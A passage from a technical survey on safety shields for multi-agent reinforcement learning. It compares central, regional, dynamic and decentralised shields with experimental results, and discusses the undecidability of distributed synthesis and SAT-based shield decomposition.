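ElSayed-Aly and colleagues ran their main tests of the central shield in four grid mazes, ISR, Pentagon, MIT and SUNY. Each maze has two agents, each with its own start and target. An agent loses 1 point for an ordinary move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other agent, and earns 100 for reaching its target. The agents used CQ-learning, an algorithm in which each agent ignores the other except where it has detected conflicts. They were trained for 1,000 episodes and evaluated on 10 more, and the results were averaged over 10 runs. Each entry below gives the result without a shield,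 then with the central shield, then with the regional shields.

| Maze | Fewest possible steps | Steps taken | Reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.66 / 7.03 / 7.31 | 89.53 / 93.85 / 93.74 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 10.96 / 12.08 / 13.20 | 88.96 / 88.44 / 84.88 | 0.20 / 0 / 0 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.93 / 28.38 / 29.96 | 30.38 / 73.94 / 37.96 | 0.90 / 0 / 0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 13.97 / 11.97 / 14.02 | 84.78 / 88.44 / 83.77 | 0.30 / 0 / 0 |

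The central shield prevented every collision, and in three mazes the agents also took fewer steps and earned higher rewards. The researchers suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. The large gain in MIT should be interpreted with some caution, because independent Q-learning, in which each agent ignores the other, solved that maze without a shield in 20.84 steps, with a reward of 77.33 and no collisions. The shield seems to have helped CQ-learning overcome a difficulty that the simpler algorithm didn't have. In the other three mazes, independent learners averaged between 11.6 and 72.6 collisions, and heavier collision penalties did not guarantee safety.

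All the shields took less than two minutes to compute, but the researchers could not synthesise a central shield for more than two agents in these mazes, because the numbers of joint states and joint actions grow exponentially with the number of agents. In a 10 × 10 grid, two agents have 100² = 10,000 arrangements and four have 100 million. Using relative positions makes these numbers smaller, but they still grow exponentially. Even with two agents and relative positions, the maze shield that Melcer and colleagues synthesised had 71,130 states before they removed redundant ones.

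In *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019) found central synthesis intractable beyond four agents in a 5 × 5 grid. They report a game graph of about 10⁸ vertices for three agents in a 3 × 3 grid and about 10²² for five agents in a 5 × 5 grid. Part of that increase comes from lengthening the look-ahead from three steps to five.

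### One shield for each region

To handle more agents, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into regions and give each its own "factored" shield. In the corridor, shield S₁ covers cells 1 to 3 and S₂ covers cells 4 to 6. The researchers still compute both in advance by solving a safety game, but each game covers only one region and has two extra actions, "join" and "leave", for agents that cross its border. Each shield can monitor whichever agents enter its region, up to a maximum number.

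At every time step, the algorithm assigns each agent to the shield for its current region. If an agent's action would take it across a border, the algorithm sends a "leave" request to its current shield and a "join" request to the neighboring region's shield. Each shield then checks the actions and requests in its region and replaces any that are unsafe. Finally, a coordination step lets an agent cross a border only if both shields accepted its requests. Otherwise, the agent takes a default safe action, which is "stay" in the corridor.

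Suppose blue stays in cell 3 and orange tries to move from cell 4 to cell 3. S₂ allows orange to leave, but S₁ blocks the pair (stay, join) because it leads to a collision. The coordination step keeps orange in cell 4, and orange receives the penalty.

S₂ must allow for this refusal because it checks its own agents without access to S₁'s decision. If a third agent moved from cell 5 into cell 4, relying on orange to leave, the refusal would cause a collision. S₂ therefore treats every departure as one that may fail, and keeps other agents out of cell 4 until orange has gone. This keeps the shields' combined decisions safe but also blocks harmless moves. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent following another towards a border. The shield for their current region has no information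 about whether the leader will be let through, so it holds the follower back even when the way is clear.

Dividing the grid into regions can greatly reduce computation. In a 3 × 3 block, each agent is either in one of nine cells or outside, so four agents have at most 10⁴ = 10,000 arrangements, compared with 100 million in the whole 10 × 10 grid. The number of arrangements for a block depends on how many agents can gather there, not on the size of the map or the number of agents elsewhere. Brorholt and colleagues point out that factored shields reduce computation little unless very few agents ever interact. The designer also has to choose the regions by hand.

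ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used one shield for each 3 × 3 block in the mazes. The agents had no collisions but took slightly more steps than under the central shield, as one would expect from waiting at borders. The researchers describe the learned policies as similar in quality, which is fair for three of the mazes, but in MIT the reward fell from 73.94 to 37.96. Each move loses 1 point, so the 1.6 extra steps can't account for a 36-point drop.

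They then tested larger teams in two navigation tasks, "cross" and "antipodal", in which each of four simulated particles has to reach a target. The learner was MADDPG, in which neural networks use information about all the agents during training but control each agent separately afterwards. Each shield covered a 5 × 5 block. Over 20,000 training episodes, the unshielded agents averaged 207.2 collisions in the cross task and 14,419.2 in the antipodal task, while the shielded agents had none in either.

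The agents earned similar rewards with and without shields in the cross task, but earned more without them in the antipodal task. Each collision deducted only 1 point and the unshielded agents had about 0.7 collisions per episode, so the penalty did little to discourage a direct but dangerous route. No central shield for four agents was available for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the shielded agents' lower reward came from avoiding collisions and how much from the borders. The survey *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) notes that the demonstrated gain in scale was also modest, from two agents to four.

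### When "stay" does not stop an agent

Regional shields rely on each agent always having a safe action available. In the mazes, that action is "stay", because an agent that stays in its cell cannot run into anyone, and the shields keep other agents out of that cell. Agents with momentum may have no such action. In the particle environment that Xiao and colleagues use, an agent that chooses "stay" continues at its current velocity.

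Suppose the corridor extends further to the right and each action can change an agent's speed by at most one cell per step. Orange has just moved two cells left into cell 4, and blue is standing still in cell 3. Orange must now move at least one more cell left, so it will enter cell 3 even if S₁ refuses its request to join. To avoid this, orange needed to slow down one step earlier, before it had sent S₁ any request.

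S₂ could prevent this by treating the border as a wall and never letting an agent approach it too fast to stop. That would be safe, but agents would brake at every border even if the next region was empty. Some rules also make stopping unsafe. For example, if robots must keep a doorway clear, a robot in the doorway cannot use "stay" as a safe fallback.

Zhang and colleagues replace the default action with a default manoeuvre in which each robot brakes as hard as it can until it stops. They call a state recoverable if this manoeuvre brings all the robots to rest without a collision. The shield lets robots follow their learned policies only if the next state is recoverable, which it checks by simulating up to 120 steps. Recoverable states play a similar role to the winning region, but there can be fewer of them, because the method excludes states in which a robot could avoid a collision only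 by swerving.

In simulations with three or four robots, this shield prevented all collisions. Without it, the learned policy kept robots safe less than half the time when there were four robots and four obstacles. Three robots reached their goals nearly as often with the shield as without it, but four robots reached theirs much less often with the shield, probably because they kept braking for one another. The method requires central control and a correct, deterministic model of how the robots move.

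A safety game that includes velocity doesn't need a manoeuvre chosen in advance, because the elimination removes every dead end, as it did for the trolley, and keeps any state from which some sequence of actions is safe. Size is again the difficulty, since the shield that Melcer and colleagues synthesised for two particles with momentum had 170,348 states, more than twice as many as their shield for the mazes.

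### Shields that merge and split

Fixed borders make agents wait and can prevent a shield from getting the information it needs to slow an agent in time. An alternative is to draw borders around groups of nearby agents and redraw them as the agents move.

Raju and colleagues do this for agents that follow given routes rather than learning. Agents within a set distance of each other, directly or through a chain of neighbours, form a communication group and share their planned routes for the next few steps. If two routes conflict, the agent with the lower priority looks for another route. If it finds none, it can push other agents one cell towards free space, but the agent with the highest priority never has to change its route. Agents lose priority when they reach their goals, so every agent eventually reaches its goal. In the worst case with 50 agents in a 50 × 50 grid, finding new routes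 took 83.5 seconds in total. Their proof assumes that moves are deterministic and that an agent can stay in any cell, so this method also depends on "stay".

Xiao and colleagues combine such groups with the safety game and call the method dynamic shielding. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. At every time step, the algorithm groups the agents, for example by position. When agents come close, the algorithm merges their shields by solving a new game that contains all of their states and actions. When they move apart, it splits the shield to save computation. It also recomputes a shield when an agent is about to leave the area it covers or when the shield expires. Agents near each other have no border between them, so a follower can move together with its leader.

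This game adds a time t, from 1 to k, to each state of the earlier game, and the agents win if they avoid bad states until time runs out. Because the game contains only what can happen within k steps, the algorithm can solve it while the agents are running, even in an unbounded environment where the whole map can't be divided into regions beforehand.

A limited look-ahead weakens the guarantee. The researchers state that every step under their shields is safe, but Brorholt and colleagues object that looking k steps ahead does not ensure safety forever. For example, if both robots push at distance 4 and speed 1, the trolley reaches its dead end after one step, but the violation comes only in the third step, even if the alarm sounds in the second. A shield that looks two steps ahead therefore allows both robots to push, and recomputing it one step later is too late to prevent the violation.

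The proof by Xiao and colleagues covers the period for which each shield is valid, but it doesn't show that the next shield will have a safe action to start from. For the trolley, looking three steps ahead is enough, because the elimination finds every dead end in two rounds and the third step covers the action that leads into one. A designer who knows how long agents need to stop can choose the number of look-ahead steps, k, to match. The distance at which shields merge must also match the agents' speed, or two separate shields may detect a conflict too late.

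The researchers tested dynamic shielding in mazes with four agents each. Both dynamic and factored shields prevented all collisions, but agents with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps and earned higher rewards. They eventually needed about as many steps as agents with no shield, which suggests that much of the delay under factored shields came from the borders.

For the particle environment, they added a "brake" action that slows an agent until it stops, and assumed that the shields knew the true dynamics. They compared dynamic shields with control barrier functions, which use a mathematical condition on the agents' state to keep them out of danger, and with agents that only received a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The results below are for "simple spread", in which agents have to reach their targets without colliding, with MADDPG as the learner in each case.

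| Agents | Reward with dynamic shields | Reward with control barrier functions | Reward with penalty only | Collisions with penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −77 | −75 | −84 | 1.3 |
| 8 | −112 | −118 | −119 | 10.0 |
| 12 | −129 | −138 | −141 | 38.2 |

Neither the dynamic shields nor the control barrier functions allowed a collision. Xiao and colleagues conclude that dynamic shields interfere less as teams grow. The averages are consistent with this, but the 9-point difference with 12 agents is no larger than the reported variation (±9 for dynamic shields and ±11 for control barrier functions). The evidence that shields work better than penalties is much stronger, because collisions under penalties rose steeply with the number of agents.

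The last experiment removed "brake" and replaced the known dynamics with a small neural network, which learned to predict an agent's next position from its position, velocity and action. The safety rate, apparently the share of time steps without a collision, stayed above 90 per cent and fell by no more than 5 per cent when the team grew from four agents to eight. The unshielded agents' rate fell by 10 per cent in one task and 20 per cent in the other. A rate of 90 per cent would still allow a collision in one step out of ten, far short of the guarantee a shield is supposed to give. Because the available actions and the model changed at the same time, it is unclear which change caused the failures. The safety proof does not cover this case because it ignores errors in the learned model, and the researchers list those errors among the method's limitations.

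They also have no analysis of how computing time grows. If all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into one central shield, and the algorithm has to solve the full joint game while the agents are moving. Crowded situations therefore take the longest to compute, and they are also where collisions are most likely. Merging also requires communication, since a shared shield must receive every group member's action before any of them moves.

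## Dividing a central shield among agents that cannot communicate

Central and regional shields must receive the agents' chosen actions before any agent moves. Melcer and colleagues removed this requirement in a 2022 paper by dividing a finished central shield into one shield per agent before training begins. Each agent then runs its own shield, and the agents exchange no messages during training or afterwards. The researchers start from a central shield because searching for separate shields directly is much harder and may be undecidable.

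### Two conditions for separate shields

A central shield is an automaton that reads the label and the joint action, while an individual shield reads the label and only its own agent's action. A set of individual shields has to meet two conditions to be safe.

First, in each shield state and for each label, every combination of actions from the agents' permitted lists must be safe.

Second, each agent must be able to work out the shield's next state without seeing the other agents' actions. Melcer and colleagues call a shield with this property unambiguous. Without it, an agent may lose track of the shield's state and choose from a list of actions meant for a different situation.

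Their example is a plant where several agents each control a valve. Every agent can see how much water flows through each valve, but not whether the other agents' valves are open. An open valve sometimes carries no water by chance, and then looks the same as a closed one. This matters if the safety rule depends on when a valve opened. In the water tank of Alshiekh and colleagues, for instance, an opened valve had to stay open for three seconds, which an agent cannot count if it cannot tell whether another agent's valve has opened.

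### Building a rectangle one action at a time

The algorithm handles each pair of shield state and label separately. It picks any safe joint action and gives each agent a list containing only its part of that action. It then goes through the agents in some order and tries to add each of their other actions. Adding an action to one agent's list allows new joint actions, because the other agents may choose anything already on their lists. The algorithm accepts the action only if all the new joint actions are safe and none makes the next shield state ambiguous.

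In the corridor from the previous section, suppose blue is in the cell directly to the left of orange, so the distance is −1, and there are no end walls. The 3 × 3 table gives the next distance for each safe joint action.

| | Orange goes left | Orange stays | Orange goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue goes left | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Blue stays | unsafe | −1 | −2 |
| Blue goes right | unsafe | unsafe | −1 |

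Starting from (stay, stay) and trying blue's actions first, the algorithm makes four decisions:

1. Blue's "left" would add (left, stay), which is safe, so the algorithm accepts it.
2. Blue's "right" would add (right, stay), which is unsafe, so the algorithm rejects it.
3. Orange's "left" would add (left, left) and (stay, left). The second is unsafe, so the algorithm rejects the action.
4. Orange's "right" would add (left, right) and (stay, right). Both are safe, so the algorithm accepts it.

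Blue may now go left or stay, and orange may stay or go right. These choices allow four of the six safe joint actions. They exclude (left, left) and (right, right), in which one agent follows directly behind the other. One pass is enough because the lists only grow, so an action that creates an unsafe combination when first checked would still create it later.

To see how ambiguity arises, suppose orange's motor overheats if orange moves two steps in a row, so orange must stay for one step after each move. The motor starts cool, and the label is still only the distance. All six joint actions remain safe, because both agents can always stay on the next step. But the shield's state must now record whether the motor is hot, which it is whenever orange has just moved.

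The first three decisions are the same as before. At the fourth, orange's "right" would allow (stay, right), which leads to a distance of −2 with a hot motor. The lists already allow (left, stay), which leads to a distance of −2 with a cool motor. The next label could then stand for either state, so the algorithm rejects "right", and orange may only stay. The difference matters for safety because blue can safely move closer when the motor is hot and orange has to stay, but when the motor is cool, orange might move into the same cell.

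This test is stricter than necessary, because each agent knows its own last action. When the distance is −2, for example, blue can infer that orange stayed if blue just moved left, and that orange moved if blue stayed. The formal definition of ambiguity in the paper's appendix therefore compares only joint actions in which at least one agent's action is the same. The algorithm compares all joint actions, so it can reject actions that the definition would allow.

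As it builds the lists, the algorithm records which shield state follows each possible next label. An agent needs only its own list and this record. At every step it looks up its permitted actions, chooses one, observes the next label and finds the next shield state in the record. All the agents have the same record and observe the same label, so they always agree on the state.

### How the order of trials gives one agent right of way

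The result depends on the first joint action and the order in which the algorithm tries the others. The table shows the results for the corridor without the motor rule.

| First joint action | Agent tried first | Blue may | Orange may |
|---|---|---|---|
| (stay, stay) | either | go left or stay | stay or go right |
| (left, right) | blue | do anything | only go right |
| (left, right) | orange | only go left | do anything |

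In the second row, the algorithm accepts all of blue's actions while orange's list contains only "right". It then rejects orange's other actions, because each would cause a collision if blue took certain allowed actions. Blue therefore has the right of way, and orange must retreat. Reversing the order gives orange the right of way. The agent with lower priority always has a safe action, because it keeps its part of the first joint action.

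Melcer (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, compares this to a stop sign, where drivers know who goes first from an order settled in advance. He describes a fixed priority order, so agents that each run the algorithm get the same result. The 2022 pseudocode instead suggests shuffling the agents at random, which could distribute priority more evenly. One computer would then have to divide the shield and distribute the result, because agents that shuffled separately could get incompatible lists.

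Other researchers choose the rectangle by size. Yang and Yoshida take one with the most joint actions, which in the corridor is the rectangle that starts from (stay, stay). Adalat and colleagues first compare the total length of the agents' lists and then the number of joint actions. The total length is four for all three rectangles, so they would choose the same one. But if both agents want to go right, the rectangle that gives blue the right of way may be better, because it lets blue follow orange without leaving a gap. The drawback is that orange cannot stop while blue is directly behind it.

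### What the theorem guarantees

Melcer and colleagues prove that the individual shields together enforce the same safety rule as the central shield and that every agent always has a permitted action. The proof goes step by step through a run. The algorithm starts from a safe joint action and checks every addition to the agents' lists, so any combination the agents choose from those lists is safe. The record then gives every agent the correct next state, so the same argument applies at the next step.

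The theorem assumes that the environment accepts every joint action in every state, and the method can fail without this assumption. Suppose two environment states have the same label, but only (0,1) is physically possible in one and only (1,0) in the other. A central shield can permit both actions, since the environment excludes whichever is impossible. Separate lists for each agent that permit both would also permit (0,0) and (1,1), which the safety rule forbids. A decentralised shield can therefore permit only one of (0,1) and (1,0), and the agents get stuck in the state where that action is impossible.

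A decentralised shield is maximally permissive if no other decentralised shield allows everything it allows and more. The method always produces one when all of the central shield's safe joint-action sets are rectangles and the next label always identifies the next shield state. The second condition holds if each label occurs in only one shield state. When both conditions hold, the algorithm rejects no safe action, so the divided shield allows everything the central shield allows. For other central shields, the paper's only guarantee is that the result permits at least as much as a table with one joint action per situation.

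Melcer later calls the results maximally permissive without these conditions, but in the weaker sense that no further individual action can be safely added to the lists. All three corridor rectangles meet this weaker definition, although one contains four joint actions and the others contain three.

### How much freedom the division removes

Melcer and colleagues ran their experiments on the same four mazes as ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. The two agents have 25 joint actions. One shield works for all four mazes because its labels are the agents' relative positions. The central shield permits an average of 23.30 joint actions across its states, and the divided shield permits 22.07. In a second task, where the agents have momentum, the averages are 21.67 and 20.81.

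The researchers describe the divided maze shield as "not much more restrictive", which is true of the average number of permitted actions. But the divided shield blocks an average of 2.93 joint actions per state, 72 per cent more than the central shield's 1.70. With momentum, the average rises from 3.33 to 4.19, or 26 per cent.

An average over all states also doesn't show which states are most restricted, or account for how often the agents visit them. In an open grid, two agents that are far apart can safely choose any of the 25 joint actions, which already form a rectangle. If the agents are side by side, 22 joint actions are safe, but the largest rectangle contains only 16. These agents start from fixed positions and have to swap places, so they are likely to meet in some of the most restricted states.

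The experiments also involve only two agents, and the loss can grow quickly in larger teams. When two agents are waiting to enter a cell that has room for one, as in Game 1, the largest rectangle contains two of the three safe joint actions. With six agents, there are seven safe joint actions, but the largest rectangle still contains only two, because only one agent can have "enter" on its list.

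### Rewards in the mazes

The agents learned separately with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. The researchers ran each configuration ten times, for 2.5 million time steps per run. Whenever an agent's shield replaced an unsafe action, the agent learned from both the action it carried out and the one it had proposed, with 10 points deducted for the proposed action. Each shield can change only its own agent's action, whereas a central shield may have to decide which of two agents to correct and penalise.

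The table gives the average reward with its standard error. The last column gives the average number of violations in 100 test episodes without a shield. There were no violations with either kind of shield.

| Start | Maze | Central shield | Divided shield | No shield | Violations without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 0 |
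| Fixed | Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Fixed | SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 | 0 |
| Random | ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Random | MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random | Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Random | SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 | 0.4 |

These violations occurred in tests after training. During training, agents without a shield collided thousands of times, according to a project poster by Melcer (2024).

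Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither shield consistently performs better and that the best result is generally within the margin of error. This slightly overstates how well the divided shield did. With random starts, its average was lower than the central shield's in three of the four mazes, and in Pentagon and SUNY the gap was more than twice its standard error. However, the divided shield did better in SUNY with fixed starts.

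The lower rewards in Pentagon seem to come from how the agents learned, since the divided shield permits good routes there. The researchers also tested agents with a shield other than the one they had trained with. In Pentagon, agents trained with the central shield earned 87.8 under the divided shield with both fixed and random starts, almost as much as under the central shield. Agents trained with the divided shield earned only 83.7 and 83.5 under the central shield, even though the extra restrictions were gone. The large standard error with fixed starts suggests that a few of the ten runs went badly, which counting permitted actions would not have predicted.

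The same tests show that agents trained with a shield still need one after training. In ISR with fixed starts, agents trained with the central shield had 50.6 violations per 100 episodes when tested without a shield, and those trained with the divided shield had 25.8. Agents trained without a shield had only 12.3, presumably because they had experienced collisions and learned to avoid some of them.

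Agents without a shield earned about as much reward as the others in most of the mazes, so these tasks are a weak test of how much reward agents lose when the shield is divided. In the MIT and SUNY mazes with fixed starts, the unshielded agents never collided in testing, so they could evidently do well without close coordination.

### Agents with momentum

In the second task, two particles move on a grid, and each action changes a particle's velocity rather than its position. Agent 1 starts nine cells above and nine to the left of agent 2. Both earn 100 points when agent 1 is nine cells below and nine to the right of agent 2. They must not collide, cross or get more than ten cells apart in either dimension. Their relative velocity is limited to two cells per step in each dimension, which is still enough to create dead ends where the agents can no longer turn or stop in time.

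The agents observed their relative position and velocity in one version, and only their relative position in the other. The learner was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and it had no memory of earlier observations. In both versions the shields used only relative positions as labels, but they could still track velocity from the change in position between steps.

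| Observation | Start | Central shield | Divided shield | No shield | Violations without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | Fixed | 70.9 ± 5.8 | 82.8 ± 2.3 | 67.8 ± 3.0 | 34.3 |
| Position only | Random | 70.8 ± 1.7 | 80.5 ± 1.4 | 33.2 ± 2.4 | 115.7 |
| Position and velocity | Fixed | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 91.6 ± 0.0 | 90.7 ± 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Position and velocity | Random | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 94.6 ± 0.1 | 93.7 ± 0.2 | 2.8 |

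Again, neither shield allowed a violation. The shields helped most when the agents saw only positions and started at random, because the learners had no memory and could not tell how fast the gap between agents was closing unless a shield's state supplied that memory.

Agents that saw only positions earned about 10 to 12 points more with the divided shield than with the central one, even though the divided shield permits fewer joint actions. This advantage did not recur when Melcer and colleagues repeated the experiment for their 2024 paper, with random starts and later rewards discounted. Agents then scored 26.0 ± 3.2 with the divided shield, 29.7 ± 3.8 with the central shield, and 17.0 ± 3.5 without a shield. The difference between the two shields is within the margin of error.

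The 2024 paper offers a possible explanation for why divided shields perform about as well as central ones. A divided shield allows or blocks an agent's action based only on what that agent observes. A central shield may allow or block the same action depending on what the other agent chooses. To an agent that learns separately, this makes the environment seem to change, which could cancel out the benefit of permitting more actions. The paper does not test this explanation. If it is right, a central shield might have a clearer advantage when one learner trains the agents together and chooses their joint actions.

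Neither task is a hard test of the second condition for separate shields. In the mazes, each label occurs in only one shield state. In the momentum task, successive positions reveal the relative velocity, which is why Melcer says the 2022 method still applies there. The experiments therefore give little evidence of how much freedom the division would remove in a system like the valve plant, where the algorithm might have to reject many actions because of ambiguity.

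### What the agents must share

Dividing a central shield still requires building it first. On a laptop, Melcer and colleagues needed about five minutes to build the maze shield and less than 30 seconds to divide it. Division time grows linearly with the number of shield states, but it also depends on the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The individual shields also contain any error in the central shield, including errors caused by bugs in the abstraction, because the division algorithm assumes that the central shield's list of safe joint actions is correct. Safety also depends on every agent following its own shield. In the corridor rectangle where orange must go right, blue is allowed to move into orange's cell in the same step. If orange's motor fails and it stays there, the agents collide even though blue followed its list.

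Finally, the method applies only if all the agents can work out the same label at every step. They can do this with incomplete observations, as the momentum task shows. But suppose a faulty sensor in the corridor makes blue read a distance of −2 as −3, where any joint action is safe. Blue may then go right while orange, which has the correct label and the right of way, goes left into the same cell.

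## Agents that cannot see the same things

The faulty sensor in the corridor caused a collision because blue and orange acted on different labels. In most real tasks, agents have different information even when all the sensors work, because each agent sees only its own surroundings. The standard model for such tasks is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Yang and Yoshida define it with the same states, actions and transition probabilities as a Markov game, but all agents share one reward, and each agent i has a set Ωⁱ of possible observations. A function gives the probability of each combination of observations. An agent never sees the state itself, so its policy can depend only on its own past observations and actions, which are called its local history.

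### What an agent cannot rule out

Suppose blue and orange see each other only when they are in neighbouring cells. Blue is always on the left, because the agents cannot pass each other. At a distance of −2, they collide if both move inwards. At −3 or further apart, every joint action is safe. An agent that sees nobody cannot tell these cases apart, so to be safe in all of them, either blue must never go right while it sees nobody, or orange must never go left while it sees nobody. This ban applies even at a distance of −5, where the agents could not collide within two steps.

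It would not be enough to permit actions that are safe in the most likely state. If an agent has the same local history in two states, its shield gives it the same list in both. An action that is unsafe in either state must therefore be off the list. For a shield without memory, the designer chooses a rectangle R(q) of safe joint actions for every state q, and agent i's list after observation o is

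Dⁱ(o) = all actions that are on agent i's list in R(q) for every state q in which agent i may observe o

Whatever the true state is, each agent's choice is then on its list in that state's rectangle, so the joint action is safe. However, Dⁱ(o) may be empty.

An agent can use memory to shorten the list of states it might be in. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) describes a single agent that keeps this list as a set B. After action a and observation z, the new set contains every state that a can lead to from some state in B and in which the agent can observe z. The update depends on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities. However, with n states, B could be any of up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 states.

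With several agents, each agent's update also depends on actions it did not see. Blue has to consider everything orange might have done. That depends on orange's list, which depends on what orange has seen. Orange's list depends on blue's in the same way.

### What no algorithm can decide

This mutual dependence makes the general problem undecidable. *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) considers several processors with fixed connections and a rule in temporal logic. Each processor needs a finite-state program, and together the programs must satisfy the rule whatever inputs the environment sends. The paper proves that no algorithm can determine, for every set of connections and every rule, whether such programs exist.

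Many individual cases are still solvable. A computer can find suitable programs, if they exist, by trying ever larger programs and checking each combination. If none exist, the search never ends, and there is no general test for when to stop. Limiting the programs' size makes the problem decidable because it leaves finitely many candidates, but a failed search then rules out only programs within the limit.

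Restricting who knows what can also make the problem decidable. Finkbeiner and Schewe proved in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that the problem is decidable exactly when the connections contain no "information fork". A fork is two processes that each receive information from the environment which the other cannot fully deduce. Two robots with cameras pointing in different directions form a fork. Game 3 has no fork, because agent 1 sees everything agent 2 sees. The simplest undecidable system has two processes, each with its own private input, and it becomes decidable if one of them also receives the other's input. In a system without forks, one can rank the processes by how much they know, and a better-informed process can predict what a less-informed one will do.

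Checking for forks is quick, but solving the remaining cases may not be. Pnueli and Rosner found the problem "nonelementarily" decidable for hierarchical systems, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time.

Tripakis (2001), in *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control*, showed that observation alone can make a problem undecidable. In the problem he studied, several observers each record some of the events in a run, then send their complete records to one place, where someone has to determine whether the run obeyed a rule. If one observer records only event a and another records only event b, nobody can tell from the records which came first. Tripakis proved that an algorithm can determine whether the records will always be sufficient to check the rule if there is one observer, but not if there are two or more. The journal version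 is *Undecidable problems of decentralized observation and control on regular languages* (2004).

The records are insufficient exactly when some good run and some bad run look the same to every observer. Tripakis explains in *Decentralized Observation Problems* that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a pair exists, because the question can encode Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable string-matching puzzle. This is true even when finite automata describe both the system and the rule. If a violation is permanent, as in a safety automaton, his proof needs three observers, and he left the case of two open.

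His survey also lists restrictions that make the problem decidable. It is decidable if one observer sees everything the others see, because the problem then reduces to a single observer. It is also decidable if each observer gives a one-bit verdict and the verdicts are combined with "and" or "or", or if the observers communicate during the run over a lossless network that keeps messages in order and has bounded delays. But according to *Distributed Asynchronous Games with Causal Memory are Undecidable* (2021), a related problem is undecidable even if agents share everything they remember whenever they meet.

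### Choosing rectangles with a SAT solver

Melcer and colleagues therefore designed a method that always finishes but sometimes reports failure even when a shield exists. They outlined it in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (2024) and published the full version that year under the same title, with "Decomposition" in place of "Decentralization". The method starts from a central shield, computed as if one controller could see the whole state. It then looks for a rectangle for each state, so that no agent is ever left without an allowed action.

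Trying every combination of rectangles would take too long, so Melcer and colleagues translate the choice into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. SAT is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers handle many very large formulas quickly. The encoding has two kinds of variables. One kind represents "state q uses rectangle d", and the other "agent i may take action a after observation o". There are three kinds of constraints:

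- Every state uses exactly one of its rectangles.
- If state q uses rectangle d, and action a is not on agent i's list in d, then agent i may not take a after any observation that it could make in q.
- Every agent has at least one permitted action after every observation.

Their game of same and opposite actions, in which only agent 1 can tell the two states apart, needs ten variables: four for rectangles, four for agent 1's actions and two for agent 2's. Suppose the solver tries {0} × {0} in the first state. The second constraint then bans action 1 for agent 2, so the third requires action 0. In the second state, {0} × {1} would ban action 0 for agent 2, so the solver must choose {1} × {0}. This assignment satisfies every constraint. In Game 3, the two possible states ban both of agent 2's actions, so the formula has no solution.

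The solver needs to consider only rectangles that cannot be enlarged, because a larger rectangle never removes an action from anyone's list. To find them, the algorithm starts with the rectangle of all joint actions and goes through the unsafe joint actions one at a time. It replaces each rectangle that contains the unsafe joint action with one copy per agent, and removes that agent's part of the joint action from the copy. In Game 1, removing (1,1) from {0,1} × {0,1} leaves {0} × {0,1} and {0,1} × {0}.

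The method can fail even when a solution exists, and adding memory does not always help. The constraints cover every state that the agents can reach under the central shield. Suppose the agents face Game 3 in one room. The central shield lets them enter because a controller that sees the hidden bit can keep them safe there. Without that controller, the room's constraints have no solution, so the algorithm reports failure for the whole task, even if the agents could stay out of the room. A designer could mark the room as bad and run the elimination again, but the algorithm does not do this automatically.

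The guarantee also requires a sound model of what agents can see, meaning that the abstraction must list every observation each agent could make in each state. If the abstraction is too coarse, the task can become unsolvable. For example, if a single abstract state covers all distances of two cells or more, an agent that is far from danger may have to act as if it were close.

### Two agents with flashlights

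Melcer and colleagues first used the four mazes from the earlier shielding experiments, but let agents see each other only within two cells, counting horizontal and vertical steps. The 2022 division method does not apply because the agents may observe different things, but even the simplest method of choosing rectangles worked. Two agents that each move one cell can reduce the distance between them by at most two, so agents more than two cells apart cannot collide in the next step. The states an agent cannot tell apart therefore all permit the same actions.

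The Flashlight task removes that margin. Two agents cross an open grid of 6 × 6 or 10 × 10 cells and see only the cells next to them. They must move at every step, so they cannot stay in place to be safe. Each agent can switch on a light that reveals the other agent up to five cells away for one step and then has to recharge. The abstraction omits the charge level and assumes that switching on the light may fail at any time. This keeps the model small, but the shield must then guarantee safety even when the light fails.

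A safe shield without memory can be built by hand here by dividing the grid into two-cell dominoes. An agent that sees nobody moves to the other cell of its domino. Two agents in the same domino would see each other, so agents that cannot see each other are in different dominoes and do not collide. Agents in neighbouring cells both know the full state and can follow a fixed safe pair of moves. However, under this shield, an agent that never meets the other one moves back and forth between two cells for ever.

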